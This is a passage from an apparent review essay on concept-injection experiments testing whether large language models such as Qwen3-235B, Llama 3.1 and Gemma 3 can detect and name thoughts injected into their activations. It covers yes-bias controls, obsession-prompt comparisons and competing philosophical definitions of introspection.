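Lederman and Mahowald built on code that Neev Parikh had published in November 2025 for an open replication of Lindsey's experiments. They used Lindsey's prompt and added 771 common nouns to his 50 words. In Qwen, they injected all 821 concepts at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials. For Llama, the main results come from 26,272 trials at eight layers and four strengths. As in Lindsey's study, the injection continued while the model wrote its answer.

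| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, lowest to highest layer | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Detection with the right concept, lowest to highest layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Both models detected injections best at layer 30, roughly a quarter to a third of the way through the network. The paper isn't fully consistent about how well Qwen did at that layer. In its priming experiment, described below, Qwen's ordinary detection rate never exceeds 36.6 percent between layers 20 and 80.

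The percentages leave out garbled and off-topic replies, which are common at high strengths and late layers. Lederman and Mahowald kept a strength only if at least 5 percent of the replies were coherent at every layer, so the rate for a single layer and strength could be based on as few as 41 of 821 replies. They also required a detection rate of at least 25 percent at the best layer. This excluded Llama's strengths from 3 to 6, where the model rarely claimed to detect anything. Choosing strengths by their results makes Llama's figures look better, much as Lindsey's search over settings did for Claude.

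There were few control trials. Qwen had no false positives in 30 trials, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, and Llama's could be as high as 5.8 percent. Both limits are far below the detection rates at the best layers but above those at the worst, so the controls can't show that the models detect anything at the worst layers.

The sampling method also hides uncertainty. Lederman and Mahowald used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and then sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 80 percent of the probability. If a reply must begin with "yes" or "no", "yes" can't be sampled unless its original probability exceeds about 27 percent. A model could therefore be quite unsure in the control trials and still deny an injection every time.

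*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports another attempt, with 400 injection trials using two concepts, "love" and "all caps". Llama didn't meet Lindsey's full criteria for introspection in any of them. At low strengths it wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The author suspects that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks.

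But he injected mainly at layer 84 of 126, about as deep as the layer that worked best in Claude, and otherwise only at layers 70, 90 and 100. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald's Llama named the right concept in only 0.7 percent of its coherent replies. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes on average, and fewer if many replies were garbled. So the two results are compatible, and the null result doesn't show what Llama would have done with an injection at an earlier layer. He also lists the small number of concepts and using a compressed version of the model as possible reasons for the failure.

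### Why apples?

Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (74.8 percent) were "apple". "Dog" came second, with 6 percent. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 percent, and it appeared often in helpful-only Opus 4's false alarms. If the models could roughly identify the injected concept, we would expect more of their mistakes to be related to it, such as "river" for "oceans".

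Part of the explanation may be that "apple" is Qwen's default example of a word. Without an injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 percent when the prompt is "Name a word", but only 2.4 percent when it is "Pick a random word". With the detection prompt and no injection, the probability never exceeds 0.014 percent at any layer. Llama, by contrast, gives "apple" a probability of 0.01 percent when asked to name a word, and its most likely answer is "Cloud".

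Lederman and Mahowald leave the cause open but suggest that steering itself may make "apple" more likely. One of their control questions supports this for Qwen. They asked, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", while injecting ten concepts unrelated to fruit, such as "editor", "program" and "situation". Qwen answered "no" without an injection but "yes" in 22.7 percent of trials with one.

The models' other wrong guesses also look like default choices. Even excluding guesses of "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts (4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale) and had more pleasant associations. Llama's wrong guesses were also more concrete and more pleasant, and they were more common words.

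However, the grading guarantees part of this result. The grader, Claude 3 Haiku, had instructions to accept any answer in the same semantic neighbourhood, so it could mark "weather" correct when the injected concept was "lightning". Only guesses with no clear connection to the concept counted as wrong. If a model had a vague idea of the concept, its near misses would count as correct, and the remaining errors would still look unrelated.

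At layer 30, Llama claimed detection in 31.7 percent of coherent replies and gave an acceptable name for the concept in 12.9 percent, or about two in five of its detections. Some information about the concept clearly reaches the answer. Lederman and Mahowald's other three experiments test whether it does so through detection or steering.

### Changing identification without changing detection

In the first of these experiments, they replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, for example "Bread." They call this priming. If a model that notices an injection can also identify the concept, the word should make little difference. But if the model notices only that something is odd, it could use the word as a clue.

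| | Detection | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, largest gain in detection (layer 75) | 22.7% → 34.1% | |
| Qwen, largest gain in identification (layer 35) | | 6.1% → 23.8% |
| Llama, largest gains in both (layer 40) | 28.7% → 36.5% | 8.1% → 17.4% |

Priming helped identification more than detection at every layer in both models, but Llama's largest gains were similar, at 7.8 points for detection and 9.3 for identification. A clue would also help a model that already had a faint idea of the concept. The experiment therefore shows that the two rates can change by different amounts, but it doesn't by itself show that they depend on different mechanisms.

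The clue also helped less than one might expect. At layer 40, Llama named the injected concept in fewer than half of its detections, even though that concept was the only word in its previous turn.

In the next experiment, Lederman and Mahowald switched the injection off at the end of the user's message, before Qwen began to answer. Qwen claimed to detect a thought about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less often. The drop was largest at the middle and late layers, where correct mentions had been most common. This directly tests Sridharan's idea of concept leakage and supports his explanation of the naming, since Qwen names the right concept largely because the vector is still active while it writes.

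The result also changes how we should read Lindsey's measure of success, which requires the model to name the injected concept. In Qwen, naming the concept mostly shows that steering was strong enough to put the word into the answer, and does little to confirm that the detection was genuine. The requirement also excludes many trials in which Qwen may have noticed the injection.

Claude may work differently. When Gurnee and colleagues injected a word only into the user's message, Sonnet 4.5 could usually name it, although they used vectors chosen for their connection to particular words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen 32B retained enough information after the injection ended to choose the injected concept from a list more often than chance. "Content-agnostic" therefore describes what Qwen 235B reports in its own words better than it describes the information available inside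 the model.

The last experiment measured how soon the models name a concept. Lederman and Mahowald ran four more trials for each concept, using early layers and high strengths at which Qwen seemed to detect injections most reliably. "Apple" and other wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

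One possible explanation is that Qwen starts out inclined to say "apple" and the steering needs time to overcome that inclination. Another is that longer replies give the vector more chances to bring up the concept. In either case, the name comes from what happens while Qwen is writing. The repeated trials also suggest this. Qwen named the right concept every time in only nine of the 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength. If detecting an injection gave Qwen the concept, Qwen should name the concept correctly about as consistently as it detects the injection.

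The models' behaviour in these experiments shows that they can detect an injection without identifying the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that detection and identification use largely separate mechanisms inside Gemma 3 27B.

### The comparison with human confabulation

Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which argued that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour without realising it. In one study, shoppers judged articles of clothing laid out in a line. They chose the rightmost item four times as often as the leftmost, but attributed their choice to the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

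*LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett & Wilson's control group* (2026), a forum post written largely by an AI system, discusses another part of the review, in which Nisbett and Wilson asked outsiders to guess which word lists would influence people's answers in an experiment. The outsiders' guesses had no relation to the real influences, but they closely matched what the participants believed had influenced them. The participants seem to have relied on the same general assumptions as the outsiders, not on special knowledge of their own minds.

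The models' wrong answers fit this pattern well. Someone who knew nothing about the injection could predict about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses by always saying "apple". Detection fits less well, because the shoppers hadn't noticed any influence on their choice, whereas Qwen and Llama correctly report one. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the models detect that something is unusual but make up what it is.

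### Hands, cows and other yes-bias controls

This account holds only if a model's "yes" reflects a real signal, so Lederman and Mahowald also tested several forms of yes-bias. They began with 20 plain questions similar to Lindsey's. For each model, they injected the ten concepts it had detected most often and asked each question 750 times.

Without an injection, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the questions. Injection made a clear difference to only one of them, the question about fruit. On the other 17, Qwen said "yes" in at most 2.9 percent of trials with an injection. Llama answered "no" to 19 questions without an injection. With one, it said "yes" more than rarely only when asked whether snakes have eyelids (11.2 percent of trials).

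Qwen had originally answered "yes" to the remaining two questions, whether it could remember previous conversations and whether an ordinary household fire can destroy a diamond. Under injection, it said "yes" only 54.0 and 51.5 percent of the time. That looks like the loss of confidence Sridharan described. But Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without an injection, so Qwen may have been undecided from the start.

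To check for a bias specific to the experimental setup, Lederman and Mahowald kept the setup and changed what the model was supposed to detect. For example, they told Qwen that it would have the feeling of having hands in half the trials. They did the same with touch, mental images and seeing the user's face. In another version, they kept the original description of thought injection but asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

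| What they asked Qwen under injection | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Whether it detected an injected thought | About 30% to 60% |
| Whether it felt as though it had hands | 29% |
| Whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow | 16.3% |
| 17 of the 18 plain questions that it normally answered with "no" | 0% to 2.9% |

The figures for hands and the cow come from layer 30 at strength 6, where detection works well. The rates for the plain questions cover all layers and strengths, including many at which injection has little effect, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, the setup clearly matters. Without an injection, Qwen always answered "no" to the question about the cow.

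Lederman and Mahowald stress that none of these rates reached the detection rate at the same layers. They suggest that Qwen is more willing to accept a plausible claim, since an experimenter really can inject a thought, and they consider the pattern consistent with Qwen having some genuine access to its internal states. But a yes-bias could produce the same order if Qwen started out closer to "yes" on the more plausible claims. The logit difference between "yes" and "no" only has to be less than 2 higher for Qwen to answer "yes" 50 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. Without an injection Qwen always answered "no", so those answers can't be used to tell how close to "yes" it started on each claim.

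The logit lens provides better evidence against a general bias. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which the models coherently denied an injection that had occurred. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, before falling in the last layers. An appendix gives far higher figures, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. On the plain questions, injection mostly lowered the ratio or left it unchanged. A general push toward "yes" should have raised it, and so should a loss of confidence, since the models favored "no" to begin with.

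Sridharan had found signs that the same Qwen model became less confident in its final answers. The results may be compatible, because some injections did raise the ratio moderately in the later layers. The logit-lens comparison also covers only the plain questions, so it can't rule out a bias specific to the experimental setup.

### Does the model report injections into other models?

In another control for that kind of bias, Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered model a transcript in which a researcher asks another AI model the usual detection question. The transcript ends before that model answers. The steered model has to judge whether the other model received an injection, though nothing in the transcript suggests that it did.

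At many layers, the models said "yes" about as often as they did about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the reports at those layers probably reflect a bias toward answering "yes" to prompts of this form. The difference between the two conditions was largest at layers 25 to 35 in Qwen and 40 to 50 in Llama, where the models' reports about themselves seemed most credible. Several later tests concentrate on these layers.

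Qwen identified concepts best at layer 70, far outside that range. Choosing the layer with the most complete successes, as Lindsey did, could therefore mean choosing one where claims of detection are less trustworthy. His study of Claude has no control with another model, so it is unclear whether this applies to the layer he chose.

The comparison with another model builds on earlier work on what introspection is. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get with the same or less computation. A model's reports about itself don't qualify if they come from evidence that anyone could use.

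### The withdrawn evidence for direct access

The first version of the paper took the gap between the models' reports of injections into themselves and into another model as evidence of direct access. If the models inferred an injection from something in the conversation, they should have drawn the same conclusion from the same conversation with another model. At the early layers, they reported injections into themselves far more often than into another model.

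But the prompt about another model was also longer, because it included a whole transcript and an introduction to it before the question. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote long prompts about the model itself. They presented the same transcript as a conversation between a researcher and "yourself", and then asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into the model. In one version, the question was "Based on your current internals, do you detect an injected thought now?"

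With these prompts, Qwen reported few injections at the early layers, about as few as it had reported for another model. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that prompt length caused the gap. The new prompts also present the exchange as a past conversation, so the format may have contributed too. Either way, the gap can't be mainly due to whether Qwen was judging itself or another model.

The result also shows that the reports are fragile. The vector was also present in the long prompts, one of which asked directly about Qwen's current state. If Qwen can tell from its activations that someone has injected a thought, it should still be able to do so after reading a transcript. The new framing may have kept the signal from affecting the answer, or made "no" a more natural reply, but the reports are of little use if a change in framing can suppress them.

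Lederman and Mahowald then used a short prompt to ask about another model. They addressed Qwen by name, introduced a second participant called "Chat", and said that the injections were into Chat. Qwen reported injections into the other model much more often than it had with the long prompt, which again suggests that length matters. At many layers, it still reported these significantly less often than injections into itself. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this gap supports direct access, but they are less confident than before because the results depend so much on wording and Qwen had never encountered a participant called "Chat" in that format.

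### What remains of probability matching

The first version had presented direct access as the alternative to probability matching, in which a steered model infers an injection from how improbable the conversation seems. The gap between the two conditions seemed to rule out probability matching, unless models are more cautious when they judge others. Lederman and Mahowald called this combination "probability matching plus modesty" and tested it by priming the prompts about both models with the injected concept, such as "blood".

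The results contradicted it in three ways. First, an unsteered model that sees "Blood." as its own previous turn should sometimes report an injection, but neither Qwen nor Llama ever did. Second, if models were reluctant to make claims about others, they should rarely have reported an injection into another model that had said "Blood." Without steering, Qwen did so 58 percent of the time and Llama 29 percent. Third, a model steered toward "blood" should find "Blood." less surprising than "Ok.", so priming should have reduced its reports of an injection into itself. Instead, those reports became more frequent at most layers in Qwen and at some in Llama.

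Qwen's judgements about the other model did behave as probability matching predicts. When Lederman and Mahowald steered Qwen toward the word in the transcript, the share of "yes" answers fell from 58 percent to as low as 34 percent, apparently because Qwen no longer treated the word as strange. The drop also counts against a simple bias toward answering "yes", which would have raised the share.

The evidence from priming still holds after the revision, but it is weaker than the first version suggested. The lack of false positives could mean that the models don't judge their own earlier text, as Lederman and Mahowald suggest. It could also mean that post-training has made them too reluctant to report an injection into themselves on the basis of one strange word. Singh and colleagues found in other tests that models can't reliably distinguish a changed input from a changed internal state.

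Probability matching may still be part of the explanation, although the increase in detection is harder to reconcile with it. Priming changes only one word of the prompt, and the rest is still about interpretability research, which should remain improbable for a model steered toward "blood". The increase was also modest, at most 11.4 points in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama, and in Llama it was statistically significant only at layers 30 and 40. The revised paper no longer claims that the models detect injections directly.

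## Do models mistake an unusual prompt for an injection?

Lederman and Mahowald found that large models can detect an injection without identifying which concept it contained. Singh and colleagues, at New York University, suspect that a model reports an injection because something about the trial is unusual, and that other unusual things would produce the same report. To test this, they gave several models a very strange prompt and injected nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, two of the models best at detecting real injections, often reported an injected thought even so.

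### A third kind of trial

The normal and injection trials in Lindsey's experiment can't separate a sense that something is unusual from a sense that someone has altered the activations. That takes a trial that is unusual but contains no injection:

| Trial | Did someone alter the activations? | Is something unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Obsession prompt | No | Yes |

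The obsession prompt, which Singh and colleagues call the "gaslight" condition, is 20 sentences that all name the same concept. If the concept is sushi, the model reads that it is obsessed with sushi, can't stop thinking about it and must find a way to bring it up in every response. After these sentences, the model gets the usual explanation of the experiment.

The team asked about these trials in two ways. In the two-option test, the model said whether it had received an injected thought, so the right answer to an obsession prompt was no. In the three-option test, the experimenter said that a third of the trials contained an injected thought, a third contained a prompt manipulated to make the model talk about a certain word, and a third were controls. The model had to begin its reply with the number of its chosen option, and the team varied the order of the options.

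### How the team chose the settings

Singh and colleagues used 32 concepts, from "olives" to "vagueness". They injected each concept's vector over the last line of the prompt, "Trial 1: What do you detect?". In most models they stopped the injection before the reply, because steering the reply as well made it unintelligible. The only exception was Gemma 3 27B, where injecting into the prompt alone had no effect even on neutral requests, so they continued the injection while it answered, as Lindsey did.

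For each model, they searched over layers and strengths, running 500 injection trials per combination. They then took the combination at which the model detected injections most accurately and reran it with 250 trials per concept. Picking the best of many settings inflates the result, a problem that affects Claude's 20 percent. The rerun removes most of this inflation, but not all of it, because it used the same concepts.

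They also tried two wordings of each test, a plain instruction and a short conversation. For the main results, they used the wording with which a model reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the two-option test. This is reasonable because the tests can't show whether a model confuses injections with something else if it can't detect injections at all. An earlier version of the paper reports that Gemma reproduced the pattern only with the conversational wording, while Llama 70B did so with both.

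### Results by model

| Model | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Very few false positives on normal trials, and a substantial detection rate | Near chance, with a strong preference for "thought injection" |
| Qwen3 32B | The same pattern | A strong preference for "control" |
| Gemma 3 27B | Largely the same pattern | Fails to separate injections from obsession prompts |
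| Llama 3.1 8B | Few false positives and some detection, but a less clear effect | Guesses at random on both injections and obsession prompts |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Almost never reports an injection | Fails |

Singh and colleagues say that if these results were evidence of introspection, Llama 70B would be considerably better at it than the Claude model Lindsey tested. But the two scores measure different things, because Llama only had to choose the right number, while Claude also had to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald's experiments show how much that requirement can lower the score.

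The clearest evidence for generic anomaly detection comes from the two-option test. Llama 70B and Qwen3 32B rarely reported an injection on normal trials, so they weren't inclined to say "injection" whatever they read. The visible text of the obsession prompt changed their answer.

The failures on the three-option test are harder to interpret, because a model that could sense only that something was odd should do fairly well on it. This is how often some idealised strategies would be right if each kind of trial were equally common:

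| Strategy | Normal | Injection | Obsession prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Only read the text | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Only sense oddness | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Do both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 70B scored near chance, so it made little use of either ability. Qwen3 32B mostly answered "control", so adding an option stopped it from reporting many of the injections it had detected before. A generic anomaly detector wouldn't behave like that. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some models favor one option regardless of the trial. Llama 70B's answers to the conversational wording fit their account better. On injection trials, it chose "thought injection" and "prompt manipulation" about equally often, as would be expected if it could detect only that something was unusual.

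The obsession trials in this test don't require introspection. The model's context contains 20 sentences about sushi, and one of the answer options describes them. A model that doesn't choose that option has failed to connect it to the sentences, which is more likely because the model has to answer before it can write out any reasoning. A model that was better at reading could pass the whole test without a detector specific to injections, by answering "prompt manipulation" if the text was strange and "thought injection" if the text was ordinary but something still seemed wrong.

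The injections may also have been unusually easy to confuse with text. The earlier version of the paper lists the best setting for Llama 70B as layer 2 of 80 in both tests, whereas Claude did best about two thirds of the way through. At layer 2, the activations for a word include little information from the context and are still close to the model's initial vector for that word. Adding a "sushi" vector there is therefore much like mixing the word "sushi" into every token of the question. However, the search went up to layer 79, and no later layer gave better results. The choice of layer also can't explain the answers to the obsession prompts, which involve no injection.

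Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the original experiment on Claude, but the obsession prompts can be tested without access to a model's internals. Anyone who can chat with a Claude model could check whether it mistakes these prompts for injected thoughts.

### Any strange text, or text about thinking?

Singh and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with a sensitivity to anything irregular. The obsession prompt is irregular, but it also tells the model in several ways that a concept is dominating its thoughts. The rest of the prompt then asks whether the model has an injected thought. The model may say "yes" because of those statements, regardless of how unusual they are.

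Results from other models suggest that oddness alone is often not enough. With no injection, Vogel's page of Latin filler made Qwen 32B even less likely to say "yes", and Qwen 235B and Llama 405B never reported an injection when their own previous turn was "Blood." These tests used different models and prompts, and a single strange word is a much weaker disturbance than 20 sentences of obsession. Still, a generic anomaly detector should have responded at least a little to a page of Latin.

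Tests in which a model has to locate the injection suggest the opposite. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 8B can often pick out the injected sentence, which takes more than a sense that something is odd. But Qwen 2.5 14B nearly always chose a sentence with typos over the injected one. Qwen 2.5 had to pick a sentence, whereas Llama 70B and Qwen3 32B could say in the two-option test that there was no injected thought.

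A different control prompt could distinguish between the two explanations. The experimenters could replace the obsession sentences with 20 sentences about sushi that are just as repetitive and out of place, but never mention what the model wants or thinks. If the models still reported an injected thought, that would be good evidence for generic anomaly detection. If they didn't, the original result would have more to do with how the models understand the phrase "injected thought".

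### Is the model wrong about the obsession prompt?

By the experimenters' definition, a model that reports an injected thought in the obsession trials is mistaken. They tell the model that they inject thoughts by inserting patterns into its neural activity, and in these trials they insert none. But a reader who skips over that definition could fairly say that someone who orders you to think about sushi constantly has put a thought into your head.

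The obsession prompt may actually strengthen Llama's representation of sushi. In an experiment on whether models can control their internal states, Lindsey asked Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In certain layers, their activations on the sentence came to resemble the vector for that word. The resemblance was weaker when he told them not to think about the word, but still above its normal level. This happened in every Claude model he tested. If the obsession prompt has a similar effect on Llama, the model's representation of sushi really is unusually active when it reports a thought about sushi, and it is mistaken about how the thought got there.

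People make this kind of mistake too. Someone may notice a tune running through their head without knowing whether they heard it in a shop that morning or remembered it by themselves. They have still noticed the tune even if they are wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues concede in a footnote that a system could monitor the content of its own states without knowing their origin, and that it could also identify the origin without monitoring anything, by learning what an injection typically looks like. An earlier version of their paper called the ability to tell injections from prompts a minimal requirement for second-order processing. They now claim only that there is no evidence that the reports track interventions on hidden states in particular.

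Models that take images as well as text can misidentify the source of an injected concept more obviously. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests whether such a model reports the concept as a thought or as something it sees in the picture. The experimenters added a second direction to the activations, meant to make the model more likely to report injections. With an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, this raised "yes" answers to 39 percent, but the model correctly reported the thought in only 2.7 percent of trials. In 49 percent, it listed the injected concept among the things it saw.

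The results depended heavily on the prompt. When the question about injections came first, the model reported none until the experimenters added the extra direction. It then reported an injection in 80 percent of trials and correctly described the thought in 38.7 percent. It gave one false alarm on 12 neutral images, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 38 percent. With the paper's standard prompt, the same direction mostly caused false alarms, in up to 83 percent of cases, and the model named thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness".

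So a model can have usable information about a concept and still attribute it to the wrong source, and changing the prompt can be enough to correct this. Claude did better on Lindsey's comparable test with text, where it could repeat a sentence accurately and also name the word he had injected over it. But he told Claude that there was a thought to report, so the test doesn't show that Claude would have recognised the word as injected.

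### Privileged access and second-order representation

Singh and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on the obsession prompt. They set two conditions for introspection and think concept injection meets only one.

The condition it meets is privileged access. Let t be the text of a trial, h the model's hidden states while it reads the text, and y the label it has to report, here "injection" or "no injection". Using the mutual information I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, the condition is

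I(t; y) is low and I(h; y) is high

Normally the text and the model's parameters completely determine the hidden states, so it is difficult to design a test that a model can pass only by using them. Singh and colleagues also examine experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels about as well as the models did, so success doesn't require privileged information. Concept injection avoids this problem because the text is identical with and without an injection. The mutual information I(t; y) between the text t and the presence of an injection y is therefore exactly zero, and a model that detects injections must be using its hidden states h.

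They think one condition remains unmet, which is that the report must come from a second-order process, one that takes a representation of the model's own computation as its input. Everything a language model does uses its hidden states. When it classifies a film review as positive, it relies on an internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody considers that introspection about the representation. They give the example of a rule that fires whenever activations exceed a threshold. This rule could detect injections better than any outside reader of the text, but it would work the same way as a rule for detecting positive reviews.

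Psychologists can separate the two levels in people. Two people may do equally well on a memory test while one has a much better sense of which answers were right. Damage or disruption to some frontal parts of the brain can impair that sense of confidence but leave memory intact. Singh and colleagues want similar evidence for language models, such as an intervention that disrupts the reports about a state but not the state's other effects. For concept injection, that could mean a change after which a model steered toward sushi still wrote about sushi but no longer reported anything unusual.

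They also argue that behaviour alone can never establish a second-order process, because a first-order mechanism could always produce the same answers. By that standard, passing the three-option test wouldn't show that a model introspects. Failing it wouldn't show that a model can't monitor its states either, since they accept that a system can do this without knowing where those states came from. The test is better suited to checking what "yes" refers to than to deciding whether models introspect.

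The threshold rule closely resembles the anomaly detector that Lindsey proposes to explain his own results. He requires a metacognitive representation, but allows that it may capture only one property of the thought, such as its being unusual in context. An anomaly detector could meet this requirement if it represents that a concept is more active than it should be, but not if it represents only that the text is strange, which is a fact about the text rather than the model's own state. Observing that a neuron fires above a threshold doesn't show which of these it represents.

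### Looser and stricter definitions

Philosophers also disagree about introspection in people. Some think it is an inner sense with its own mechanism. Others think people learn about their own minds largely by inference, as they do about other people's. Singh and colleagues criticize only claims of the first kind of introspection and consider the standard for the inferential kind comparatively easy to meet.

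The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish give one of the loosest definitions of introspection. A system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour, even if it doesn't represent them as mental states. Zakharova objects in *Missing the Subject* that this definition covers far too much, because many systems that clearly don't introspect also monitor and regulate themselves.

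Zakharova thinks that introspection also needs a subject that persists over time, and that language models have none. Her other condition is that the introspector can't be mistaken about whose state it is. A person in pain may be wrong about the cause but can't wonder whether the pain belongs to someone else. At many of the layers Lederman and Mahowald tested, a steered model reported injections into another model about as often as into itself. If it was responding to its own disturbance, it attributed that disturbance to the wrong model, the error that Zakharova says introspection rules out. Lederman and Mahowald thought a bias toward "yes" was more likely at those layers, in which case the model hadn't detected anything.

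Experiments on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, show that whether a model counts as introspecting can depend on the definition of introspection. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had models estimate their own temperature and counted this as introspection in the loose sense. Zakharova replies that a model could work out the temperature from the text it has already written. Song and colleagues also ran temperature experiments and found that models can seem to introspect by the loose definition while failing theirs, which requires a model to be more reliable than an outsider who uses no more computation.

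It isn't clear whether detecting an injected concept meets that definition. An outsider who sees only the text can only guess whether a concept was injected, but one who can read the activations could probably catch most injections with a simple program that compares those activations with normal ones. That outsider would then easily outperform a model that notices one injection in five.

*Introspection in LLMs* uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to form and use a true representation of itself as having some attitude toward one of its internal states, roughly "I am thinking about sushi". In *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Shiller similarly holds that introspection represents mental states as mental, not just the things they are about. He imagines someone with "introspective blindsight", who can reliably guess the answers to questions about their own mind without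 any experience of looking inward, and says it is debatable whether this counts as introspection. A model that answers "yes" when a thought is injected but can't identify the thought would be in a similar position.

If a model has a mechanism that signals unusually strong activity for the context, and the signal leads it to say "yes", these definitions give different verdicts:

| Definition | Would this count as introspection? |
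|---|---|
| Kammerer and Frankish | Probably, if an injected concept counts as a mental state |
| Lindsey | Probably, if the signal is about the model's own activity |
| Song and colleagues | Only if outsiders can't read the activations |
| Singh and colleagues | Not without evidence of a second-order process |
| *Introspection in LLMs* | Only if the model represents the activity as its own state |
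| Zakharova | No |

Kammerer and Frankish could agree with Zakharova on all the facts about a model and still disagree about what to call them, so no further injection experiment would settle their disagreement. Lindsey's dispute with Singh and colleagues is also partly about what to call the facts, because both sides consider an anomaly detector a plausible explanation.

But they also leave open the factual question of whether injections and obsession prompts lead to "yes" through the same mechanism. Researchers could find the parts of the network that produce the answer on injection trials and switch them off. If the model then stopped reporting injected thoughts on obsession trials too, the two would share a mechanism, as generic anomaly detection predicts. If it kept reporting them, the obsession prompt would be producing the same answer by another route, perhaps through its statements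 about the model's thoughts.

A detector that responds mainly to injections might also respond to some prompts. Singh and colleagues noted in the earlier version of their paper that, for most injections, some text would probably put the model into a similar internal state. If so, no model could distinguish every injection from every prompt, and the useful measure would be how often a model confuses an injection with the kinds of text it normally encounters.

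## Gemma 27B: tracing the mechanism behind the reports

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues trace how an injection leads Google's Gemma 3 27B to report that it detects one. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Lindsey as one of two advisers, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They found that Gemma has learned to answer "no" by default, and that an injection suppresses the features that produce that answer. They did not test whether a prompt like Singh and colleagues' obsession prompt suppresses the same features.

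### Garlic, silk and "Trial 30"

The team used 500 concepts: Lindsey's 50 and another 450 from 20 categories. They chose layer 37 of 62 and strength 4, the setting at which Gemma most often both detected an injection and named the concept. Its responses reported an injection in 38.2 percent of injection trials, and both reported an injection and named the right concept in 22.3 percent of those trials. There were no false positives. Each concept had 100 trials, so a lucky choice of setting can't have inflated these rates by much. But the rates come from the most favourable setting, in the best-performing of the similarly sized open models the team tried.

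Detection rates varied widely around this average. Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90 percent of the time and never detected 63. For example, it detected garlic in every trial and silk in none. It tended to do well on concrete, distinctive concepts, such as thunderstorms and scorpions. The concepts it never detected include abstract ideas, such as karma and scepticism, and some ordinary objects, such as pillows and mirrors. Vector length explains little of this variation, since its correlation with detection is only −0.15.

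An injection can also affect what Gemma writes without Gemma reporting it. With "irony" injected, Gemma denied detecting anything, then wrote that it felt like a character in a philosophical joke.

The team found no false positives, but the prompt numbers each trial and they used only the numbers 1 to 10. Some higher numbers reliably produce false reports. "Trial 30", for example, makes Gemma say that it detects a thought about apples. Nothing about the number 30 suggests an injection, so Gemma's "no" is less reliable than a false positive rate of zero implies.

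### Seven ways of asking

The team tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma and on Qwen3-235B:

| Version | What the prompt does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gives a 50 percent chance of an injection | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Sceptical | Gives a 20 percent chance and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
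| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalizes mentioning any concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Requires the form "Detection: Yes/No" | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations, or as something on the tip of the tongue | Less detection, more false positives |
| Unprompted | Explains nothing and asks, "Notice anything unusual?" | Less detection, more false positives |

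Qwen detected more injections than Gemma with the first three versions. The anti-reward version is a stricter test of Shiller's playwright objection than the one Lindsey ran on Claude. A model that answers "yes" only as a way of bringing up garlic should stop doing so when mentioning garlic loses the reward. Both models kept detecting injections, which makes the objection hard to maintain for these two models.

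If a rigid answer format can suppress detection in Gemma, experiments that require a one-word answer may underestimate how well the model can detect injected concepts. *Introspection or entropy?* used such a format, although it measured logits as well as answers.

All seven versions contain a question about injected thoughts or something unusual. None contains an unrelated question in the same format, like Lederman and Mahowald's questions about hands and cows, so they can't rule out a bias toward "yes" that depends on the format.

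Macar and colleagues also varied the prompt format and which speaker had to detect the injection. Gemma still distinguished injection trials from controls, though less well, when the conversation was plain text, when it had no speaker labels, and when the "user" had to detect the injection instead of the assistant. It had no false positives in any of these formats. But it reported injections in control trials when the prompt told a story about an AI, or had a researcher called Alice question an AI called Bob. The ability isn't confined to the assistant character, but Gemma's reports are less reliable outside a normal conversation.

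### Where the "no" comes from

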